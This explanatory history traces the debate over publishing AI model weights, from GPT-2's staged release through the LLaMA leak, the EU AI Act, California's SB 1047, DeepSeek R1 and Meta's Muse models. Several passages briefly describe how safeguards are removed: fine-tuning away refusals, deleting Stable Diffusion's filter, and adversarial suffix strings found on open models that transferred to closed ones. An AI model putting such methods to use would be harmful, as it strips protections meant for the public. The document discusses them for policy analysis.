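# How the debate over the safety of open-weight AI models changed, 2019 to 2026

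## GPT-2 and the first argument over withholding a model, 2019 to 2022

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Since 2019 researchers, companies and governments have disagreed about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Supporters of publication want outsiders to be able to check the models, build on them and run them without a company's permission. Opponents worry that some people would use the models to do harm, and that a developer cannot take a model back after publishing it.

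"Open-weight" is a looser label than "open source". The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights but may keep the training data and code private. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* explains that some AI researchers refuse to call a model open source unless its developer also publishes the training data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers.

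The company behind a closed model can monitor how people use it, filter requests, ban accounts, fix faults or switch the model off. It can do none of this to copies that people have downloaded. Removing the original download doesn't delete existing copies, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it (train it further) to add abilities or remove trained refusals. Most arguments for delay start from the fact that a developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back one it has released.

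### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI, then a research lab little known outside its field, announced a language model called GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word, using 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent text. AI labs at the time usually shared their trained models, but OpenAI published a paper and only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions.

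OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said the model was withheld because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and spam and phishing. The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from press coverage and does not appear in the announcement, which was much more tentative. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

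In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it changed its stance to what it called a "staged release", a plan to publish larger and larger versions. Wikipedia's *GPT-2* dates the third version to 20 August, and ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) dates the full model to 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters (individual weights) | Share of the full model |
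|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller counts as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older articles still use those figures.

OpenAI withheld the weights partly to gain time. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but expected that withholding the weights would at first reduce the number of organisations able to do so and give the field time to discuss what such systems would mean. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Between stages of the release, OpenAI also gave selected partners the larger models to study.

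OpenAI also presented withholding GPT-2 as practice for stronger models. Its announcement cited biotechnology and cybersecurity, fields that have long debated how to publish research that others could misuse, and offered GPT-2 as a case study for AI. Jack Clark (2024), who had worked on the release, recalled in *Import AI 375* why this seemed urgent inside OpenAI. His colleagues were already studying how ability grows with scale, and when they looked at GPT-2 they saw all the successors that someone could build by making it bigger.

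One weakness of the arrangement was that the developer chose its own outside auditors. An auditor who published unflattering results might lose early access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the auditors instead.

### The case for publishing

Much of the academic language-processing community disliked the decision. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, summed up the community's complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get publicity.

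The fullest statement of the critics' side came from Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in The Gradient, an online magazine he helped edit. Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict the destructive kind because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, whereas deception loses most of its force once people know it is possible. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, but society came through "relatively unscathed" because everybody had heard of Photoshop. On this view, the safest course was to make text generators widely known, and publishing the model would do that better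 than describing it on a research blog.

Zhang also argued that the danger was small. OpenAI had picked its best samples by hand, and even its showpiece, a news story about talking unicorns, gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples, and that the right ones came much closer to the hand-picked stories. He thought withholding the model would do more harm than releasing it, because researchers advance by building on each other's published models and nobody can check an extraordinary claim without the model. He expected people to trust OpenAI because of its reputation, but a less honest lab could use the same policy to keep its claims from being checked.

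He did allow for a short delay in releasing the most dangerous deceptive technologies, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them. OpenAI ended up doing nearly that, though it never committed to a date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

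### What the interval was used to learn

OpenAI and its partners measured some of what the two camps were arguing about. They reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which appeared in August with the third version of GPT-2 and in revised form in November, after the fourth.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the figure partly reflects human selection. The result still counts against Zhang's claim that no sample was good enough to misuse.

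Researchers at Cornell then had people rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. This is an early case of reasoning from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. But the 774-million version was part of the baseline only because OpenAI had published it less than three months before. Compared with the 355-million version, the full model's score was 0.84 points higher, rather than 0.19. A developer that releases a model in stages and compares each stage only with the last can therefore add a large risk in total, even if each increase looks small.

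GPT-2's output was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text, and the classifier caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Even at 99.9%, a platform that screened a million genuine posts a day would wrongly flag about a thousand of them. Text from larger models was harder to classify, and fine-tuning lowered the detectors' accuracy further.

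Fine-tuning also made GPT-2 easier to misuse. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and generated synthetic propaganda for each. They showed that an extremist group could do this, but found no group that had done so.

OpenAI did not find misuse elsewhere either. It saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code, instructions or actual cases, though it conceded that it could not see everything. This result was consistent with both sides' positions. Critics would expect it from a model too weak to be worth abusing, while OpenAI could answer that it had withheld its strongest version throughout the observation period.

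### The people who rebuilt it

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of Grover, a similar model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own model.

By the end of August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, and that they had reproduced many of its results with no previous experience in language modelling. Google donated the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Much of their code came from Grover, whose developers had released the training code but kept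 the largest model's weights private. The students also defended publication as a safety measure, arguing that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by other such models.

After that, OpenAI's delay offered little protection. Larger models than GPT-2 were public by November, but OpenAI said it had stuck to its original plan in order to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

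Connor Leahy, then a student, started from much the same opinion as the Brown pair but reached a different decision. He trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model, announced that he would publish it on 1 July 2019, and asked people to argue him out of it. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not persuade him, but he changed his mind after a later one with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Leahy still thought GPT-2 itself fairly harmless. He decided against publishing because he came to think that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

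His copy of GPT-2 was poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he reported that it scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29 on three standard tests of word prediction, where lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51. He doubted that his copy wrote as well as the smallest public version of GPT-2. He withheld it anyway, partly because a skilled person might use it as a shortcut to something stronger and partly because releasing it would undercut his argument.

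In July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that went on to produce several large open-source language models, according to Longterm Wiki's *Connor Leahy*. Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, in 2022, and Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy* now lists him as US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. He has also called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier training runs, according to PrometheusRoot's *Connor Leahy*. His 2019 argument about future models is more consistent with that call than with his work at EleutherAI.

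### Access through an API

In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, through an API and withheld the weights. It published no further language-model weights until 2025. The API addressed part of the safety problem, since OpenAI could monitor customers and cut them off, and it gave the company something to sell. Other leading developers later adopted the same approach, but EleutherAI kept publishing weights. In 2022 Meta published weights for most of its OPT models, and the BigScience Workshop, an international research collaboration, published them for its model BLOOM. That year Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, with hosted access first and weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

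By then, competition had also become a factor in whether to release models. On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed his board to propose that the company release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run at home, before Stability or someone else did. He wrote that this would help discourage "others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to find funding. The email came out in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit, and Simon Willison (2026) quotes it on his blog.

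### What GPT-2 showed

People who made the decision in 2019 have since disagreed about its lesson. Clark, who was at the rival lab Anthropic by 2024, concluded that OpenAI had named the right misuses but misjudged nearly everything else about them. The misuses appeared years later, with much better models, and did less damage than he had feared. OpenAI had expected attackers as skilled as its own researchers, but abuse spread only once the tools became simple to use. OpenAI had also not listed what Clark considered the most disruptive use so far, cheap filler text written to earn money online.

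Clark also suspected that withholding the model had led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students fit this description, but Grover, which he counted among the copies, fits it poorly because its makers adopted OpenAI's caution. His stronger argument was that nobody can control a technology whose price falls as fast as GPT-2's did. He estimated that training a GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later, while Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the later cost at around $20. This is an argument against trying to withhold a given level of ability permanently, but OpenAI had asked for a delay of months, and it got one. Clark came away doubtful about licences for AI developers and about rules that make large open models harder to deploy. He remained confident in only one recommendation from 2019, that governments should measure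 what AI systems can do.

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. The only way to prepare for such a jump, it said, is to treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it said it had done this with GPT-2. It now expected steady progress, and favoured releasing systems and learning from their use.

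Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this rewriting history. He objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, as the company now recommends, and that none of it had depended on a belief in a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

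The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage's account. It does not mention AGI, and it cites spam, fake news and safety concerns that "may grow over time". But it does present the decision as a rehearsal, which is how OpenAI described it in 2025. The steps Brundage describes also became the plan only in May 2019.

Brundage was more concerned with how the new account would be used. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the GPT-2 decision a mistake, but worried that people would remember only that OpenAI had looked silly, without working out why the decision was wrong, and would respond too late when a model did require caution.

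## The Llama leak and the fight over law, 2023 to 2024

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case. This was more open than OpenAI's API but more restricted than a public download. Each approved researcher received the complete files, so Meta depended on all of them to keep the weights private. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the files spread quickly by BitTorrent. CyberScoop reported that one person asked for the link to be added to Meta's GitHub page.

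Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. They acknowledged that full access to a model allows research that an API does not, and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition. But they wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", and that nobody could now update or control the copies.

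The senators reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The comparison is a little unfair, because LLaMA was a raw text predictor that nobody had trained to refuse requests, though the senators were objecting to that lack of training. The actual misuse they could cite was minor. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on it, after it gave wrong and troubling answers. The senators asked Meta nine questions, including what it had done to assess the risk of a leak, how many researchers it had approved, whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead, and whether it had any policy for deciding that a model was too capable to publish.

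Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI in general. Zuckerberg declined to comment, though Meta reaffirmed its "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta dropped the research-only restriction and released Llama 2 for commercial use as well. Unlike the first Llama, it came with chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that the licence still excluded commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and did not let anyone train other language models on Llama 2's output. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, called Meta's use of the term "open source" misleading.

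### The case for limits on the most capable models

Seger and colleagues, a group led from a research institute called the Centre for the Governance of AI, also made the period's fullest argument for withholding some models. They accepted that open source had done far more good than harm in software, and thought existing models probably did not pose the most extreme risks. They worried about models that might soon help non-experts make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argued that developers should not publish some of those models, "at least not initially".

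Their main argument was about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it tends to help defenders, because many people look for flaws, somebody writes a fix and users install it. Seger and colleagues thought each of these steps works less well for an AI model. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple fix. Even when there is one, users may not install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw won't. Meanwhile, attackers gain a lot from having the weights. For example, they could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code.

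One model's weights can also help people attack other models. Researchers used Llama 2 and another open model to compute strings of characters that, when added to a request, made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights were private. This supports both sides of the debate, since the researchers needed open weights to find a weakness that the closed models shared.

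Seger and colleagues wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, including abilities that fine-tuning could add. For risky models they recommended staged release, or access through an API for researchers and auditors. They asked governments to enforce this through measures such as liability, fines or licences, because they did not expect every company to do it voluntarily.

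Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took a similar view. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Hinton compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. Bengio, who had published his research openly for decades, argued that a company should not decide alone whether to publish a model that could do great harm.

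### The case for openness

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with both. He thought people who feared language models greatly overrated what the models could do, and that laws based on those fears would leave a handful of companies in control of AI. He wanted governments to regulate products that use AI, but not AI research and development.

He was among more than 1,800 people who signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. The signatories granted that people could misuse open models, but argued that the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They also warned that rushed regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. Other signatories included three people from the French start-up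 Mistral, France's digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot, and Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who had rebuilt GPT-2.

The statement conflicts less with Seger and colleagues' paper than it appears to. Its signatories acknowledged different views on how developers should release open models and did not claim every model is safe to publish. Someone could sign it and still want to withhold a model that testing showed could help people make biological weapons.

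Zuckerberg went further in his essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published on 23 July 2024 with Llama 3.1. The model's largest version, with 405 billion parameters, competed with the best closed models of the time. His case was partly commercial. He argued that Linux, a free operating system, had overtaken its closed rivals because so many people improved it, and he expected the same of AI. He added that Meta did not want to build its products on a competitor's platform, as it had to on Apple's phones, and that it lost little by giving models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

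On safety, he distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse. He thought open models would have fewer accidents because more people could examine them. On misuse, he argued that a model adds little to what people can already find online, and that large institutions could use the same models, with far more computing power, to stop small attackers. He also expected China to steal the weights of closed models anyway, so keeping them closed would mostly deprive universities and small companies of access. His argument about computing power works better for spam and hacking, where defenders can scan more messages or code, than for biological weapons, where they also need vaccines and hospitals.

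### The US executive order and the NTIA inquiry

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, set a compute threshold for reporting. A company training a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Developers who published their weights had to report too, but the order did not stop them from publishing. No open-weight language model of 2023 came near 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

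The order also required the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments in February 2024. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, jointly urged "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models.

OpenAI (2024) supported both open and closed releases in its comment, but gave an example in favour of closed ones. It had worked with Microsoft to find state-backed hackers using its models and cut off their access. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

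OpenAI proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should test them for catastrophic risks, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. For an open release, the tests should include changes that an attacker could realistically make, such as fine-tuning. OpenAI did not want this duty to apply to cheaper models, because the tests could take up much of a small developer's budget. It also expected the most advanced abilities of the time to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company did, so it argued that a developer with a dangerous model could delay release to give the people who run critical infrastructure a warning and time to prepare. OpenAI had made a similar argument for delay with GPT-2, but had not named who should use the time.

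NTIA reported on 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's essay. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if the risks grew. It judged open models by their marginal risk, as Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) had urged. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed no new obligations for developers who published weights, and left the monitoring to the government.

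### The EU AI Act

The European Union had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021, and by late 2023 the main dispute was over general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models. In a joint paper, they proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and wanted the law to focus on how people use AI. They feared that strict rules would hold back Europe's few competitors to the American companies.

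France's main hope was Mistral, founded in Paris earlier that year. Two of its three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta, and the company had released its first model through a BitTorrent link. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and lobbied for lighter rules. Mistral's plans were less open than its campaign suggested. In February 2024, two months after negotiators had agreed on the Act, the company launched its strongest model as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

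The compromise gave open models a partial exemption. Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Article 53(2) of the EU's AI Act lifts the two documentation duties for a model if its provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it under a free and open-source licence. Lawmakers reasoned that such a model is already fairly transparent. They kept the duties on copyright and training data because weights reveal little about either. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict use above a certain number of users, which would exclude Llama 2.

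The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", because publishing a model makes it easier to inspect but no less dangerous. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, though a provider can contest this. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The Act does not forbid publishing such a model, but it requires the provider to manage risks after release and does not explain how to do so when the provider cannot recall copies or monitor their use.

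These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model generally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

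### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which he first titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, on 7 February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform about as well. The performance clause mattered to open-source developers because it set no minimum cost, so small groups could have come under the bill as training became cheaper.

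Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to build a mass-casualty weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A developer that ruled out such capabilities had to certify this under penalty of perjury.

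The bill required a developer who could not rule out such a capability to be able to shut the model down. The shutdown had to reach "all copies and derivative models" on computers in the possession of "a person", and the bill did not specify which person. If "a person" meant anyone, a developer could not publish the weights and still comply. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described the duty as a "kill switch".

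Wiener said he had meant the shutdown requirement to cover only models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, and promised to clarify this. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces an amendment that limited the requirement to machines held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". By then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

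Wiener made further changes in August. According to the bill's backers in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would never count as a developer, and no agency could change that figure. Fortune (2024) reported that civil penalties had replaced criminal ones for lying to the government, and that a proposed new regulator was gone. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dropped the planned Frontier Model Division but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community.

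### When a stranger fine-tunes the model

Suppose a firm spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A stranger then spends $5,000 fine-tuning it to remove its refusals.

Under the February text, the stranger's version was a "derivative model", however much the stranger had changed it. The firm had nearly all the duties. Unless it had ruled out hazardous capabilities, it had to take reasonable measures before release to stop people from using the model, or any derivative, to cause a catastrophe. It also had to set requirements for people who made derivatives, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. The clause on periodic safety reviews did not exclude makers of derivatives, but this looks like a drafting error, and an amendment soon corrected it.

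Under the final text, the firm had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, which excluded the stranger's. But it still had to test the model before release, take reasonable care over safeguards and withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophes such as mass casualties. Its tests had to consider what would happen if someone fine-tuned the model or removed its safeguards. A firm that ignored these possibilities could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of its computing costs, or $20 million here, if the violation led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count as critical harm.

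The stranger would have had no duties under the bill after spending $5,000, but could have had extensive duties after spending more. The bill's two main thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, imply a price of $1 million for every 10^24 operations. At that price, the bill would have assigned responsibility as follows.

| Stranger's spending on fine-tuning | February text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
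| $5,000 | Derivative, the firm's responsibility | Stranger owes nothing; firm answers for harm its own model "materially enabled" |
| $20 million (2 × 10^25 operations) | Derivative, the firm's responsibility | Derivative, the firm's responsibility |
| $40 million (4 × 10^25 operations) | Derivative, the firm's responsibility | Stranger becomes the developer of a new covered model, with full duties |

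Read literally, the definition in the first row of the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for less is neither a derivative nor a new covered model. A court would still have had to decide whether the firm's original release had materially enabled the harm. The amendments therefore helped people who fine-tune open models much more than they helped companies that publish very large ones.

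### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also backed it. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it created no licensing regime.

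Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Meta and Google also sent critical letters, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. OpenAI's position is harder to explain than Meta's, because its comment to NTIA five months earlier had proposed that developers of very expensive models test them for catastrophic risks before release, much as the bill required. Some Democrats in Congress objected too, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems" after the August amendments.

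In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it to punish companies whose carelessness led to harm and to enforce fewer detailed rules before any harm occurred. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

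The bill passed both houses in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so even the most basic uses of a large model would face strict standards. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

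He did not mention open source, though much of the argument over the bill had been about it. His reasoning only partly favours open-source developers. Seger and colleagues had also warned that small, specialised models can be dangerous, citing drug-discovery software that researchers had turned to designing chemical weapons. A law that addressed this danger would have to cover many developers whom SB 1047 did not. His objection about high-risk settings is closer to LeCun's view that governments should regulate uses, but a developer who publishes weights cannot know where people will use them.

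Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It relies mainly on disclosure, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

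## How near-frontier open weights became normal and were disputed again, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which worked through a problem in writing before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower cost. Goldman (2025) recalled in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that R1 shook the industry. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, followed with strong open models. Near-frontier open models, those within about a year of the best closed ones, soon came mostly from China.

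The disputes of 2023 and 2024 were mostly about what American companies should publish. After R1, a Chinese company could release a comparable model regardless of what Meta or California decided. Zuckerberg had predicted in 2024 that China would steal the weights of closed American models. DeepSeek released the weights of its own model, and many Americans began to see open models as a way to compete with China.

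On 31 January 2025, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing weights. Altman answered that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the company's highest priority. He was talking about strategy and did not withdraw any of OpenAI's safety arguments, though people have since quoted the remark as a change of mind. He had already considered an open release in his 2022 email to the board, as a way to discourage rivals.

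The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 said open models had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It left the decision to publish with developers and promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power. The government now wanted American companies to publish more open weights, whereas a year earlier NTIA had only advised against restricting them for the time being.

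On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The larger of its two versions ran on a single high-end Nvidia chip and the smaller on a laptop. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, saying the weights could not be taken back once released. OpenAI fine-tuned copies of the model to make them as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, a test much like the one it had proposed to NTIA. It released the model after the results stayed below the level it classed as high risk.

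OpenAI gave up little by publishing gpt-oss. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Goldman quotes, said the company built it only from publicly known components and so revealed none of the techniques behind its best products. Although OpenAI was now willing to publish useful models, it still kept its best ones closed, including GPT-5, which it released two days later.

### Meta's change of course

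Meta, meanwhile, was becoming more cautious about releasing open weights. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that his thinking had not really changed, but Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him giving them two reasons for holding models back. He said some models were now so large that few outsiders could run them, so publishing them might mainly help competitors, and that models approaching superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

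Fortune (2025) pointed out that Zuckerberg had already raised the safety reservation on a podcast in 2024, when he said that a big enough change in what AI could do might make publishing it unsafe. The worry about competitors was a reversal, because his 2024 essay had argued that giving away any one model would do Meta little harm.

LeCun, who had argued for openness inside Meta, left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a closed product. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the last Llama models had met a lukewarm reception. Zuckerberg said open models would follow.

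On 10 August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that people can run on a laptop. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). The release was due in the "coming weeks" (Axios, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). In early September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether its weights would follow (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

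Meta kept its August promise about nine weeks later, on 15 October, when it published the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open under its own licence with some commercial limits. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that it met the company's thresholds for release. By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed, so its policy was now roughly the same as OpenAI's the year before. Alexandr Wang, who runs the Superintelligence Labs, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

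Zuckerberg's case for openness had also grown more ambitious. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published with Glimmer, he argued that safety comes from a balance of power. He reasoned that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. On this view, the most dangerous course is for a few labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that this turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the first problem is whether anyone can control the systems.

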